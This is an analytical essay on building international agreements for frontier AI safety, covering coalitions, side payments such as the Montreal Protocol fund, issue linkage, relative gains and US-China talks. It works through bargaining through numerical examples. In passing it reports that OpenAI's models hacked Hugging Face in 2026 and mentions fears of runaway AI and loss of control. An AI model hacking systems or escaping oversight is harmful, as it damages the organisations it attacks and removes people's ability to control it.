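The United States is currently the power least willing to accept binding limits on frontier developers, so a coalition without it could form soonest. The Paris Call's signatories include some of the obvious members of such a coalition, but they have not put those who stay out at any disadvantage.

A coalition's best tool would be access to its members' markets. The EU, Japan, Britain and Canada could require every frontier developer to pass common tests before selling a model there. American companies earn money in these markets and would probably comply if the tests were reasonable. But such a rule would apply only when a model is sold. A company could sell a tested model in Europe while training a more dangerous one at home, or using it only inside the company.

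The coalition could close this gap by making access depend on a developer's conduct everywhere. The Basel Accord worked this way, requiring internationally active banks to hold capital against their worldwide assets. An AI version would bar a company from selling any model in the coalition's territory unless it let inspectors verify how it trained all its models. Developers would find this condition much harder to accept, and the US government might forbid the inspections.

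Closing their markets would also hurt the members. Japanese banks needed access to New York and London more than American and British customers needed Japanese banks, but European businesses, hospitals and armed forces that rely on American models have few equally good alternatives. A developer that knew this could wait instead of complying. The US government could also threaten the more hesitant members one at a time, as it did over shipping.

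The chip supply chain seems to offer more leverage, but a threat to cut off the United States would not be very credible. The Netherlands controls the export of ASML's machines, and firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply other parts of the process. Belfield considers this chain more concentrated than the nuclear trade, where between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled dual-use goods. These governments could in theory deny American developers new chips, but they depend on the United States for their defence, and ASML's machines contain American components, so Washington could retaliate in kind. The chips already in American data centres would also keep working. The same governments could still usefully refuse to help third countries evade a standard.

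### An AI coalition without China

A coalition that included the United States but not China would be far stronger, because it would cover most of the leading developers and nearly all of the chip supply chain. Belfield's proposed import ban, the Secure Chips Agreement, depends on this coverage, since it would extend existing American export controls. He would use the same incentive domestically, where a company that refused oversight could not assemble enough chips for a frontier training run.

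The denial can influence China only if it ends when China complies. In the worked example, C joins because joining ends the penalty. If C expects a penalty of 7.5 whatever it does, the penalty doesn't affect its decision and it stays outside. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips for reasons of military and economic competition. China would gain little by accepting verified safety rules unless the United States offered to relax those restrictions in return, and such an offer would be difficult for a government that wants to keep its lead.

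Denying China chips also becomes less effective the longer it continues, because each year gives China more reason to build its own chip industry. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites, since control over large concentrations of chips would then matter less. Closing markets to Chinese products would also do little, because several Chinese developers publish their weights online and customs controls cannot stop people from downloading them.

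### The developer outside

If a coalition manages all of this but one frontier developer stays out, that developer's models can still cause harm inside the coalition, even if nobody there is allowed to buy them. The least careful developer may largely determine the risk to everyone. A government under a chip embargo has little reason to report incidents to the countries that imposed it, or to admit their inspectors. Some developers might also move staff and training runs to countries outside the coalition, as factories have sometimes moved to escape pollution rules.

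Going ahead is worthwhile only if the standard still gives enough protection without the outsider. At a standard of 5, B's cost is 12.5 and its full benefit is 25, so B is better off with no standard if C's absence removes more than half of that benefit. For A, the threshold is about 69 per cent. A common rule for protecting model weights would probably still be worthwhile for B without China, but a ceiling on the capability of new models probably would not be without the United States.

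## Side payments and issue linkage

Willing states can reward a reluctant one for signing as well as punish it for refusing. The reward may be a side payment of money or technology, or a concession on another issue. Underdal's law leaves such rewards out, but diplomats often use them. The size of the reward needed depends on what the reluctant state could expect without one. For AI standards, it also matters whether the reward would help a rival build better models.

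### The price of C's consent

In the worked example, the three states' combined gain is highest at a standard of 5, where C loses 2.5. If C's refusal would leave all three with no agreement, a payment slightly above 2.5 is enough to make it sign. A and B gain 40 between them at that standard, so they can easily afford it.

C may be able to ask for more. If it could hold out for its favourite standard of 2, where it gains 2, it would lose 4.5 by moving to 5. The same move is worth 13.5 to A and 4.5 to B, so together they would pay up to 18. Any payment between 4.5 and 18 leaves C better off than at 2, and A and B jointly better off too.

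| What happens without a payment | Least C accepts to sign at 5 | Most A and B would pay |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 2.5 | 40 |
| A standard of 2 for all three | 4.5 | 18 |
| A standard of 4 for all three | 2.5 | 4 |
| A and B adopt 5 alone and lose a quarter of their benefit | 7.5 | 16.25 |

The states can strike a bargain in every row, but they have only 1.5 to share when the talks would have reached 4 without side payments. Side payments are therefore worth most when the talks would otherwise fail or end well below C's acceptance limit. In the last row, the payment C needs equals the penalty that would have made it join the coalition of A and B.

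A and B also have to agree on how to divide the payment. B gains only a third as much as A when the standard moves from 2 to 5, so if they split the payment equally, B will refuse any total above 9. Each would also prefer that the other pay. A side payment can therefore require a separate agreement among the states that finance it.

### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the best-known side payment of any international treaty. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and which destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The first version required members to freeze their output of CFCs and later halve it.

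The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries easier terms. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that those using less than 300 grams of the chemicals it controlled per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. The treaty also promised help with replacement technologies, but many developing countries did not trust the promise. Countries that stayed out faced a penalty, because members had to stop importing the chemicals from them within a year after the treaty took effect in January 1989.

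China and India refused to join anyway. Rich countries, with less than a quarter of the world's people, consumed 88 per cent of the CFCs, and the two governments thought those countries should pay to solve the problem. China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Both countries still used little, but they had 35 per cent of the world's population and demand was rising fast. Pfluger cites a projection in which growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four followed the treaty's rules. China and India were becoming indispensable, because a treaty without them would have worked for a while and then failed.

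The members met in London in June 1990 to revise the treaty, and both countries sent delegations. Mostafa Tolba, head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), told the meeting that two of the nations still outside the treaty represented over a third of mankind. He said such nations needed incentives to skip the CFC phase of industrial development, and that without full agreement on these incentives "there could be no meaningful Protocol" (UNEP, *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1990).

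The members set up a fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and agreed that it could grow by up to $80 million as more countries joined. The terms did not name China or India, but after Tolba's speech it must have been clear that the extra money was mainly for them. Britain similarly offered at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers of the chemicals joined.

The fund pays a developing country's "incremental costs", the extra expense of giving up the chemicals, including converting factories, buying patents and retraining workers. Seven developing and seven industrialised countries run it. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither payers nor recipients can outvote the other. A new article also required members to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes to developing countries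 on fair and favourable terms.

At the same meeting, members replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, again allowing developing countries extra time. China and India were therefore considering a stricter treaty than the one they had refused. UNEP records that the Indian delegate said the new text met many of her country's concerns, and that she and her Chinese colleague would recommend joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Multilateral Fund lists a budget of $510 million for the next three years, more than three times its first budget.

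It is harder to tell how much of this the money achieved. Pfluger thinks China and India joined mainly because of the fund and the technology transfer, but that the threat of trade sanctions mattered too. China's exporters wanted to keep selling to member countries, and its environment agency gained staff and authority by running the fund's projects. India had fewer reasons to join. Two thirds of its users were small or informal businesses that the government hardly knew how to find, and critics at home complained of "green imperialism". In Pfluger's view, India signed because it saw no better way to get the help and avoid the sanctions.

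The timing doesn't show whether the payment or the trade penalty persuaded the two countries. The penalty had been in the treaty since 1987 without persuading either, which suggests that the payment made the difference, but the import ban took effect only in 1990, the year the members created the fund. Pfluger, following the economist Scott Barrett, thinks such payments probably work only alongside a credible penalty.

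Conditions were also unusually favourable. DuPont and other producers at first called substitutes costly and unrealistic, then developed them fairly quickly. Consumers didn't care which coolant their refrigerator contained. Every country eventually had to reach zero, so negotiators didn't have to divide up a permanent allowance. The sums were also small, with the American share of the first budget at about $13 million a year. Even so, one major contributor insisted that the fund should set no precedent for other negotiations.

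None of the payers had much reason to fear what they were paying for. A Chinese factory that made refrigerators with a new coolant was no more threatening to the United States than one that used CFCs. Supplying advanced chips as a side payment would give a country more reason to fear the result.

### Trading one subject for another

Governments often find it awkward to pay each other in cash, because voters resent it and a proud government may not want to accept. Issue linkage can replace cash payments. James Sebenius's 1983 work on adding and removing issues in a negotiation defined linkage as the simultaneous discussion of two or more issues for joint settlement. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett had argued in 1979 that linkage lets states agree when settling each issue alone would divide the benefits too unevenly.

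Suppose that A restricts exports to C. If A lifted the restriction, C would gain 7 and A would lose 6, so A won't lift it without something in return. C would lose 4.5 by moving from a standard of 2 to one of 5, so it won't do that on its own either. If they settle both issues together, A gains 13.5 from the standard and loses 6 on exports, while C gains 7 on exports and loses 4.5 on the standard. A comes out ahead by 7.5 and C by 2.5, without any payment between them.

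Linkage can also work inside a single treaty, as with the trade of disclosure for inspection in the earlier three-provision example. But each side's negotiators need the authority to give what the other wants, and the American and EU negotiators lacked that authority in the Council of Europe talks.

The best quantitative test of whether linkage works comes from military alliances. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) combines a database of alliance treaties with failed negotiations found in diplomatic histories, because signed treaties alone leave out the trade offers that failed and so cannot show whether such offers helped. The full data cover 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945 involving at least one European state, of which 181 produced an alliance and 127 did not. Alliances suit this test because states usually negotiate trade separately, so a trade offer in alliance talks is probably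 a deliberate linkage.

Poast then compared negotiations that included a trade offer with ones that did not, matching them on features such as the parties' military strength and whether they shared borders. For 1860 to 1945, an offer raised the probability of an alliance by 36 percentage points, according to his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. The dissertation also examines buffer states, which lie between two recently warring rivals and make risky allies. Other countries invaded or occupied these states less often when their alliances contained trade provisions, and their allies broke the terms less often.

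The 36-point estimate rests on very few cases, since the data contain only twelve trade offers, some from before 1860. Historians may also have left out offers made in talks that failed, and when Poast allowed for this, the effect was at most 23 points. For 1815 to 1859, he found that trade offers lowered the chance of agreement by 51 points, though he urges great caution about so small a sample. He had expected no benefit in those years because governments did not yet value free trade much. Governments may also make trade offers mainly when they are already close to agreement, and matching can correct for that only if the data capture how close they were.

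Poast thinks that linkage should work in nearly any context if it works where a state's survival is at stake, but this is doubtful for rivals. A country that offers trade to a future ally strengthens its own side, which partly offsets the economic concession. The United States may see making China richer or better equipped as a further drawback. The alliance data therefore show that linkage can close a deal between states that want to cooperate, which is weaker support for a bargain over frontier AI.

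Evidence from trade talks bears more directly on domestic opposition. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the EU over their protected farm markets. She argues that linking farming to other sectors helped overcome domestic resistance by raising the stakes, and that an institution such as the WTO makes the link more credible. Exporters who stand to gain from the rest of a package have a reason to oppose the farm lobby. An AI treaty linked to trade might win similar support in the US Senate.

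### How rewards can backfire

A and B cannot observe how much C values the protection, so C can gain by appearing more reluctant than it is, and payments increase that gain. Suppose C persuades them that its b is 1 instead of 2. Without payments, they would think C's acceptance limit was 2 and settle there, which would give C a gain of 2 instead of the zero it gets at 4. With payments, they would think a standard of 5 caused C a loss of 7.5, and might pay that much when the true loss was 2.5. C would then gain 5 from the deception.

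A claim alone would convince nobody, so C has to back it with something that also hurts C, such as delay. *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation* (Harstad 2007) models this problem with two countries bargaining over how to clean up pollution that crosses their border. Each knows how much it values clean air, but not how much the other does. A country that cares little about clean air is harmed less by waiting, so it can show its reluctance by delaying, and the pollution continues in the meantime.

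*Organizing Cooperation* (Harstad 2003), which presents an earlier version of the model, explains why side payments can make this worse. A country that looks reluctant already gets away with doing less, and if side payments are allowed, the other country may even pay it, so it has more to gain from holding out. But payments also make it possible to compensate the country that can do more. They also let each side reveal its preferences more quickly, since a country that offers to clean more for money reveals something about what it values. Side payments help if these benefits are large enough. Otherwise the two countries may do better to agree in advance to ban payments and adopt identical policies, because neither then gains by delaying.

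Governments can also choose who negotiates for them. Harstad (2008) finds in *Do side payments help?* that when payments are possible, each side has a reason to appoint a negotiator who values the project less than it does. Such a negotiator can extract a better price, but if both sides appoint one, they will approve too few projects.

The ozone fund's designers limited the reward for exaggeration by tying payments to documented costs. Applicants had to deduct any savings, and the committee examined each project that cost more than $500,000. China and India gained by holding out from 1987 to 1990, but afterwards neither could simply choose how much it was paid. An AI fund could likewise pay for security equipment or trained inspectors against receipts. It could not easily compensate a state for the commercial or military advantage it gives up by limiting its own developers, because that loss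 is not a documented expense. Delay would also do harm, since developers would go on training more capable models during the negotiations.

*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* gives a reason to link separate issues, which is that one may have more enforcement power than it needs and the surplus can help enforce the other. Suppose a state would gain 4 by cheating on a trade deal and lose 10 when its partner retaliated, but would gain 5 by cheating on a safety deal and lose only 3. Separately, the trade deal would hold and the safety deal would not. If any breach ended both deals, the state would gain 9 by cheating on both and lose 13, so both would hold. Linked deals can also fail together if the combined gain from cheating exceeds the combined loss.

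If a technical advance raises the gain from cheating on safety to 11, however, the state gains 15 from cheating on both deals and still loses 13. It then breaks the trade deal as well, which it would have kept if the two had been separate. *Linkage Politics* describes a similar risk between domestic and international politics, where a breakdown of cooperation in one can spread to the other. Requiring one agreement to cover several subjects can therefore make cooperation more or less likely, as *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) also found in a model of trade and pollution.

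### Chip controls, distillation and tariffs

American and Chinese officials have had two obvious issues to trade concessions on since their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI. According to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation treated this concern as academic and quickly turned to American export controls on advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, later said that China naturally saw any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". Both accounts appear in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a May 2026 newspaper report that relies heavily on former American officials.

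Each side had something the other wanted, which is when linkage should help. But there is no sign that China offered a safety commitment in exchange for chips, so its delegation may only have been complaining. The United States was also unlikely to accept such a trade, because the export controls protect its lead in AI. When the two presidents agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, the controls stayed in place.

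In September 2026 the Americans deliberately kept controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of their talks with China. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, met Chinese officials in New York to discuss trade and the proposed incident channel. Greer said the controls were not on the agenda, although China had long wanted to reopen the issue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

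The presidents agreed on the channel a few days later, so the exclusion did not prevent a modest agreement. It may even have helped, because neither side had to settle its hardest dispute first. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that such a channel requires only that both sides recognise shared vulnerabilities (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). A limit on training would demand much more, and China has objected to measures that could stop it catching up. The United States had ruled out the concession most likely to persuade China to accept such a limit.

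The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, followed new American restrictions on advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction over the restrictions behind the leaders' show of warmth. The meeting produced no specific safety mechanism, though the restrictions may not be the reason, since Trump already opposed global AI regulation. But they make it harder for China to believe that the US would loosen its chip controls in return for better conduct on safety.

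China could offer a concession of its own by curbing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models in "malicious campaigns", and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless. An earlier White House memo said that the copies cost a fraction of the original and that the companies deliberately removed its security protections.

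If the accusations are right, Chinese curbs on distillation would protect the American lead and reduce the number of powerful models without safeguards. China could hardly promise to stop something it denies doing, but the two governments could adopt a reciprocal rule against it without assigning blame. American developers could watch for suspicious use of their own services, so the United States would not depend entirely on Chinese reports. In return, China would probably want chips, and a large enough supply could restore the capability it had given up.

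Tariff cuts would be easier to offer. Ng reports that the two countries have agreed on a framework for $30 billion of tariff cuts and extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. These agreements came from the same series of meetings as the AI channel, but nobody has shown that one was given in exchange for the other. Their new Board of Trade deals only with goods that neither government treats as strategic, which suggests that both prefer to keep sensitive technology out of ordinary commercial bargaining.

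The United States and China also already exchange tariff cuts for other concessions. China has suspended export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the United States wants China to buy more farm products. If the governments tied AI inspections to the truce as well, a dispute over soybeans could end the inspections. Linking the incident channel to the truce would be especially unwise, because the two countries need the channel most when their relations are worst.

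American officials have their own version of Harstad's worry about feigned reluctance. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China is uninterested in general AI or ignorant of its risks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes a fear in Washington that China will use its lag behind the United States to win concessions, as Americans now believe it did when it joined the WTO. China does depend on scarce chips, but a country that is truly behind can still have a reason to exploit that in a negotiation.

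### Offers that improve safety without helping a rival catch up

Safety research could serve as an in-kind side payment, much as substitutes for CFCs did. But some of it makes models more useful as well as safer. Training from human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research and also improved models' capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four risks of joint work. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in shared software.

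They conclude that the most suitable subjects may be verification methods and shared protocols. Tests for nuclear or biological misuse are riskier, because a good test can reveal what its designers know about weapons. Their most useful precedent is from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited if neither had an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

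The likely effects of the main offers differ considerably:

| Offer | Possible benefit for safety | Effect on the rival's AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| More advanced chips for China | Could buy inspections or training limits | Raises it directly |
| Chinese curbs on distillation | Fewer powerful models without safeguards | Protects the American lead |
| Lower tariffs | None directly, but could buy other commitments | Small and indirect |
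| Joint research on making models safer | Better safeguards in both countries | Possibly large |
| Shared tests for weapons-related capabilities | Earlier warning of dangerous models | Small, but may reveal secrets |
| Shared verification methods and protocols | Makes other promises easier to check | Probably small |

Help of the last kind lowers the cost of meeting a standard rather than compensating for it. Suppose A gives C tools that halve C's cost at every level of strictness, from s²/2 to s²/4. C's acceptance limit then rises from 4 to 8. At a standard of 5, C gains 3.75 instead of losing 2.5, so it needs no further payment. C also has less reason to feign reluctance, because tools for testing and inspection are worth little to a state that does not test or inspect.

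Help with compliance, such as inspector training or better inspection tools, works when the burden of complying is what holds a state back. It could help a country without trained inspectors join an incident-reporting or testing agreement, and it might persuade China to accept a check that reveals less about its data centres. It would do little about the American objection to limits on frontier developers, which is about losing a lead. Better inspection tools would not make up for that loss, and other governments would struggle to offer enough in trade. Only a close competitor such as China could offer to hold back its own developers under the same limit. The value of that offer to the United States would depend on whether it wants to be safe from China's models or to stay ahead of them.

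## How rivalry between states changes the argument

Underdal assumed that each state counts only its own payoff. In the worked example, C therefore doesn't mind that A gains 24 from a standard of 4 while C gains nothing. This assumption may fit countries that share a fishery, but it is less convincing for the United States and China, which constantly compare their AI industries and might one day use the technology against each other. A state that counts its rival's gains as losses to itself may refuse a standard that would otherwise make it better off.

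### The debate over relative gains

Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. Grieco (1988) used it in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* to attack theories in which international institutions help states cooperate. Because no authority above states can enforce their promises or protect them from attack, Grieco described states as "defensive positionalists", which care more about stopping others from getting ahead than about gaining as much as they can. Such a state may turn down an agreement that brings it large benefits if its partner would benefit more.

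Grieco also proposed a formula. If a state gains V from an agreement and its partner gains W, the agreement is worth

V − k(W − V)

to the state, where k measures how much the gap matters to it. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, points out that the formula is milder than Grieco's verbal argument. Suppose the state gains 25 and its partner 60. Under the verbal argument it refuses, because its partner gains more. But if k is 0.7, the agreement is still worth 0.5 to it, and it accepts. Lieshout also complains that Grieco neglects what happens without an agreement. A state may loathe the fact that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it will, and still join if a common enemy would otherwise destroy it.

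Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derives states' concern about relative gains from the constraints they face rather than from a preference for being ahead. A rival's larger gain matters if the rival can later turn it into a threat, for instance because war is no longer too destructive to be worth fighting.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when more states are involved. A simple case suggests why. If two states care only about the difference between them, a deal that benefits them equally is worthless to both. But if they also compare themselves with a third state that gets nothing from the deal, both have a reason to sign because they pull ahead of it.

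Grieco replied to Snidal and Powell in a joint exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He objected that Snidal had used assumptions to avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons to care about gaps in gains.

Frontier AI is unusually close to Snidal's two-state case. Many governments want a say in the rules, but only the United States and China have developers that could plausibly overtake each other's. The relative-gains argument is weaker in trade because each state has many competitors, a condition that frontier AI largely lacks. Powell's question is harder to answer because nobody knows how easily a state could turn a lead in AI into a military advantage.

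Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, writes that the Biden administration saw AI as a race the United States could lead but not necessarily win, while the Trump administration thinks the country can and should win. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world has much more reason to worry about a rival's gains.

### Rivalry in the worked example

Suppose that C subtracts from its own gain a fraction k of the average gain of A and B. (This is a slightly simpler version of Grieco's formula. A k of 0.2 here has the same effect on C's limit as 0.25 in his.) C then values a standard at

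2s − s²/2 − k(6.5s − s²/2)

and its acceptance limit is 2(2 − 6.5k)/(1 − k).

| k | C's acceptance limit | Total gain of A, B and C at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 31.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.75 | 21.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 2.1 |
| Above about 0.31 | No standard | 0 |

At k = 0.2, C refuses even a standard of 2, which it would like best if it ignored the others' gains. C would gain 2, but A would gain 14 and B 8, and C counts a fifth of their average gain, or 2.2, as a loss. When k is above about 0.31, C rejects every standard, however weak. A fairly small amount of rivalry can therefore do as much damage as complete indifference to the risk.

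Rivalry lowers only some states' limits. If B used the same formula, its limit would stay at 10, because the average gain of A and C always equals B's own. Concern about rivals' gains most affects the state that gains least, which in this example is already the least willing.

Rivalry also raises the payment C needs to accept a standard of 5. When C ignored the others' gains, 2.5 was enough. At k = 0.2, it needs about 5.9. A and B can still afford that, but if they regard C as a rival too, they will count what C receives as a further loss to themselves.

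Nobody has measured k for any government, and the example treats a unit of gain as worth the same to every state. A more serious problem is that much of what A gains from a safety standard is protection from accidents, which it can't use against C. Governments have more reason to resent a rival's gains in money, capability or military strength. The formula therefore probably overstates C's reluctance when a standard only protects people, and it leaves out a standard's effect on the balance of power.

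That effect can reverse the result. Suppose that A leads C in AI, that both now have a b of 2, and that each unit of strictness narrows A's lead. C counts this as an extra gain of 0.5 per unit, and A counts it as a loss of 0.5. C's acceptance limit rises from 4 to 5, while A's falls from 4 to 3. A is now the least willing party, although it fears accidents as much as C does.

### How far China is behind

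Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. The comparison includes GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from December 2025. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the lag was "several months or more". *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the lag might reach nine months.

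Other reports make the gap sound negligible. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent.

These figures do not necessarily conflict with a lag of several months, because a small percentage can represent a lot of progress. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, from any country, were 8 points behind the best closed ones on its index. That gap is only about 5 per cent of GPT-5's score of 150, but it is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it took four months to cover on average. A lag in months is more useful to a negotiator because it indicates roughly how long the leader could stop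 advancing before the follower caught up.

The gap in computing is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against about 6 million from the American company Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's, so its total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Smuggling would do little to close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei obtained ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

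China's shortage is mainly of chips, not buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than in computing power. Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out the American chips that Chinese developers already own or can rent abroad.

### What a common limit would cost each side

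A limit on training computation would currently restrict the United States more than China. Epoch AI estimates that three Chinese models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Alibaba's largest open Qwen3 model, each took between 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its more speculative estimates for American models from the same year are 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. The ban in Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, which starts at 2.5 × 10²⁵, would have prohibited both American models but none of the Chinese ones. It would also have made America's larger supply of chips less useful for training and shifted the competition towards better algorithms, where China has less of a disadvantage.

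McBride and Thierer (2025) warn in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that if the United States accepts new limits, other nations will use them to catch up or even race ahead. They call it foolish for the country to "tie its own hands". Chan's testimony suggests another reason a ceiling would hurt China less. He says Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare and government rather than to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual work. A country that can pursue its main goal with existing models gives up less by not training bigger ones.

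How much a treaty would disadvantage each country depends on its design, however. If a treaty let each country keep its current models but forbade better ones, it would preserve the American lead. If it required developers to guard their model weights, it would burden China more, because many Chinese developers publish theirs. Governments outside the two powers have noticed this. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

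Trump's refusal of global limits and Xi's calls for safeguards would make sense if both leaders had a compute ceiling in mind and cared about their relative positions. But they would also make sense if Xi simply worried more about the danger. A standard that set China back more than the United States, such as the one on model weights, would help to distinguish these explanations. If Xi supported it and Trump still refused, relative gains would explain neither position well.

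### When one careless developer endangers everyone

The rivals discussed so far gain different amounts from a standard. But rivals might gain almost equally if a single badly controlled model could cause a catastrophe in both countries. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 example is an island where each resident maintains a stretch of the dike. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so building the rest higher achieves nothing.

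Rivalry does less harm here. A state can't benefit from its rival's caution while its own developers remain careless, because those developers could still cause the disaster. Carelessness is therefore not always the better choice, so the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Snidal finds that relative gains, or how much a state gains compared with its rival, matter much less outside the prisoner's dilemma.

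The gains are also more equal. If A and C were the only states and both had a b of 8, they would gain equally from every standard, so neither could resent the other for gaining more. C's limit would be 16 at any k below 1. The danger would have the same effect as the common enemy in Lieshout's alliance, which makes a state tolerate its partner's gains because refusing would be worse.

Whether AI is such a problem is disputed. If the best defender could protect everyone, having the most capable models would be a safety measure. McBride and Thierer take roughly this position, arguing that global AI safety depends on continued American leadership and that AI is already strengthening American cyber defences. Roytburg reports that Clément Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the Security Council how his company responded when OpenAI's models hacked it in the summer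 of 2026. The safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using them for defence, so it used an open model from China. The case supports part of McBride and Thierer's argument, but not their preference for American leadership.

A strong defender is probably more useful against hacking than against an engineered disease, which could spread widely after one release. AI is likely to pose some dangers that depend on the weakest link and others that depend on the strongest defence. Only the weakest-link dangers give rivals a clear reason to want strict rules for themselves as well as for each other.

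### Belief and compliance

A real weakest-link danger changes a government's position only if the government believes in it and expects its rival to comply. Suppose C's b would be 8 if it were certain of both the danger and A's compliance, but it assigns them probabilities p and q. If A cheats, C bears the cost of the standard and gains no protection. C's expected gain is therefore 8pqs − s²/2, and its acceptance limit is 16pq.

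| C's belief in the danger (p) | Sure that A complies (q = 1) | Three in four (q = 0.75) | Even odds (q = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 50% | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 25% | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Doubt about the danger and doubt about the rival's compliance multiply, so a government that gives even odds to each accepts a quarter of what it would accept if it had neither doubt. Better evidence about the danger will also do less good if the government still expects its rival to cheat. The table leaves out the possibility that a rival that cheats also moves ahead, which would lower the limit further.

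#### What the two governments believe

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he posted that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice), according to Roytburg. A president could say both things and still take the danger seriously, if he judged that existing law was enough or that losing the lead would be worse.

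Other parts of his administration seem more worried. Bessent proposed the incident channel with China, and *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) cites a newspaper profile of him that described a standing effort within the administration to monitor risks ranging from catastrophic misuse to runaway systems. Werbach adds that when the administration cut back its work on AI standards, it kept the work on cybersecurity and alignment (making models do what their developers intend) because officials recognised that failures there could be catastrophic. These actions are better evidence of what the administration believes than the president's posts, though none of them required the government to give up much.

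Xi didn't specify a danger when he urged safeguards at the White House. China's most concrete diplomatic step of the year was founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. China promoted the body to developing countries mainly as a way to share AI, so its creation is weak evidence of how seriously Chinese leaders take the risk of a catastrophe.

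Unofficial contacts are a little more encouraging. Kelly and colleagues, three American policy researchers, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 discussing loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too capable and autonomous for people to oversee. They concluded that the two governments had a basis for structured talks. But they had gone there to argue for such talks, and they report no commitments from Chinese officials.

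A shared fear of losing control of AI would not lead rival states to accept every limit in a treaty. Werbach thinks both countries have a stake in preventing models from acting in ways their creators did not intend, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent an accidental nuclear launch. However, he doubts that either will give up using AI for cyberattacks or for recruiting spies. The two governments may agree completely that these uses are dangerous in an enemy's hands and still refuse a limit, because each finds them useful.

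#### What each could check

McBride and Thierer argue that neither rival could trust the other to comply. Nuclear weapons need rare, bulky or expensive components that inspectors can track. But checking AI models would probably require access to the models, their data and private code, and no government or company is likely to grant that to a competitor. They add that states tend to cheat on commitments when their security or prosperity is threatened.

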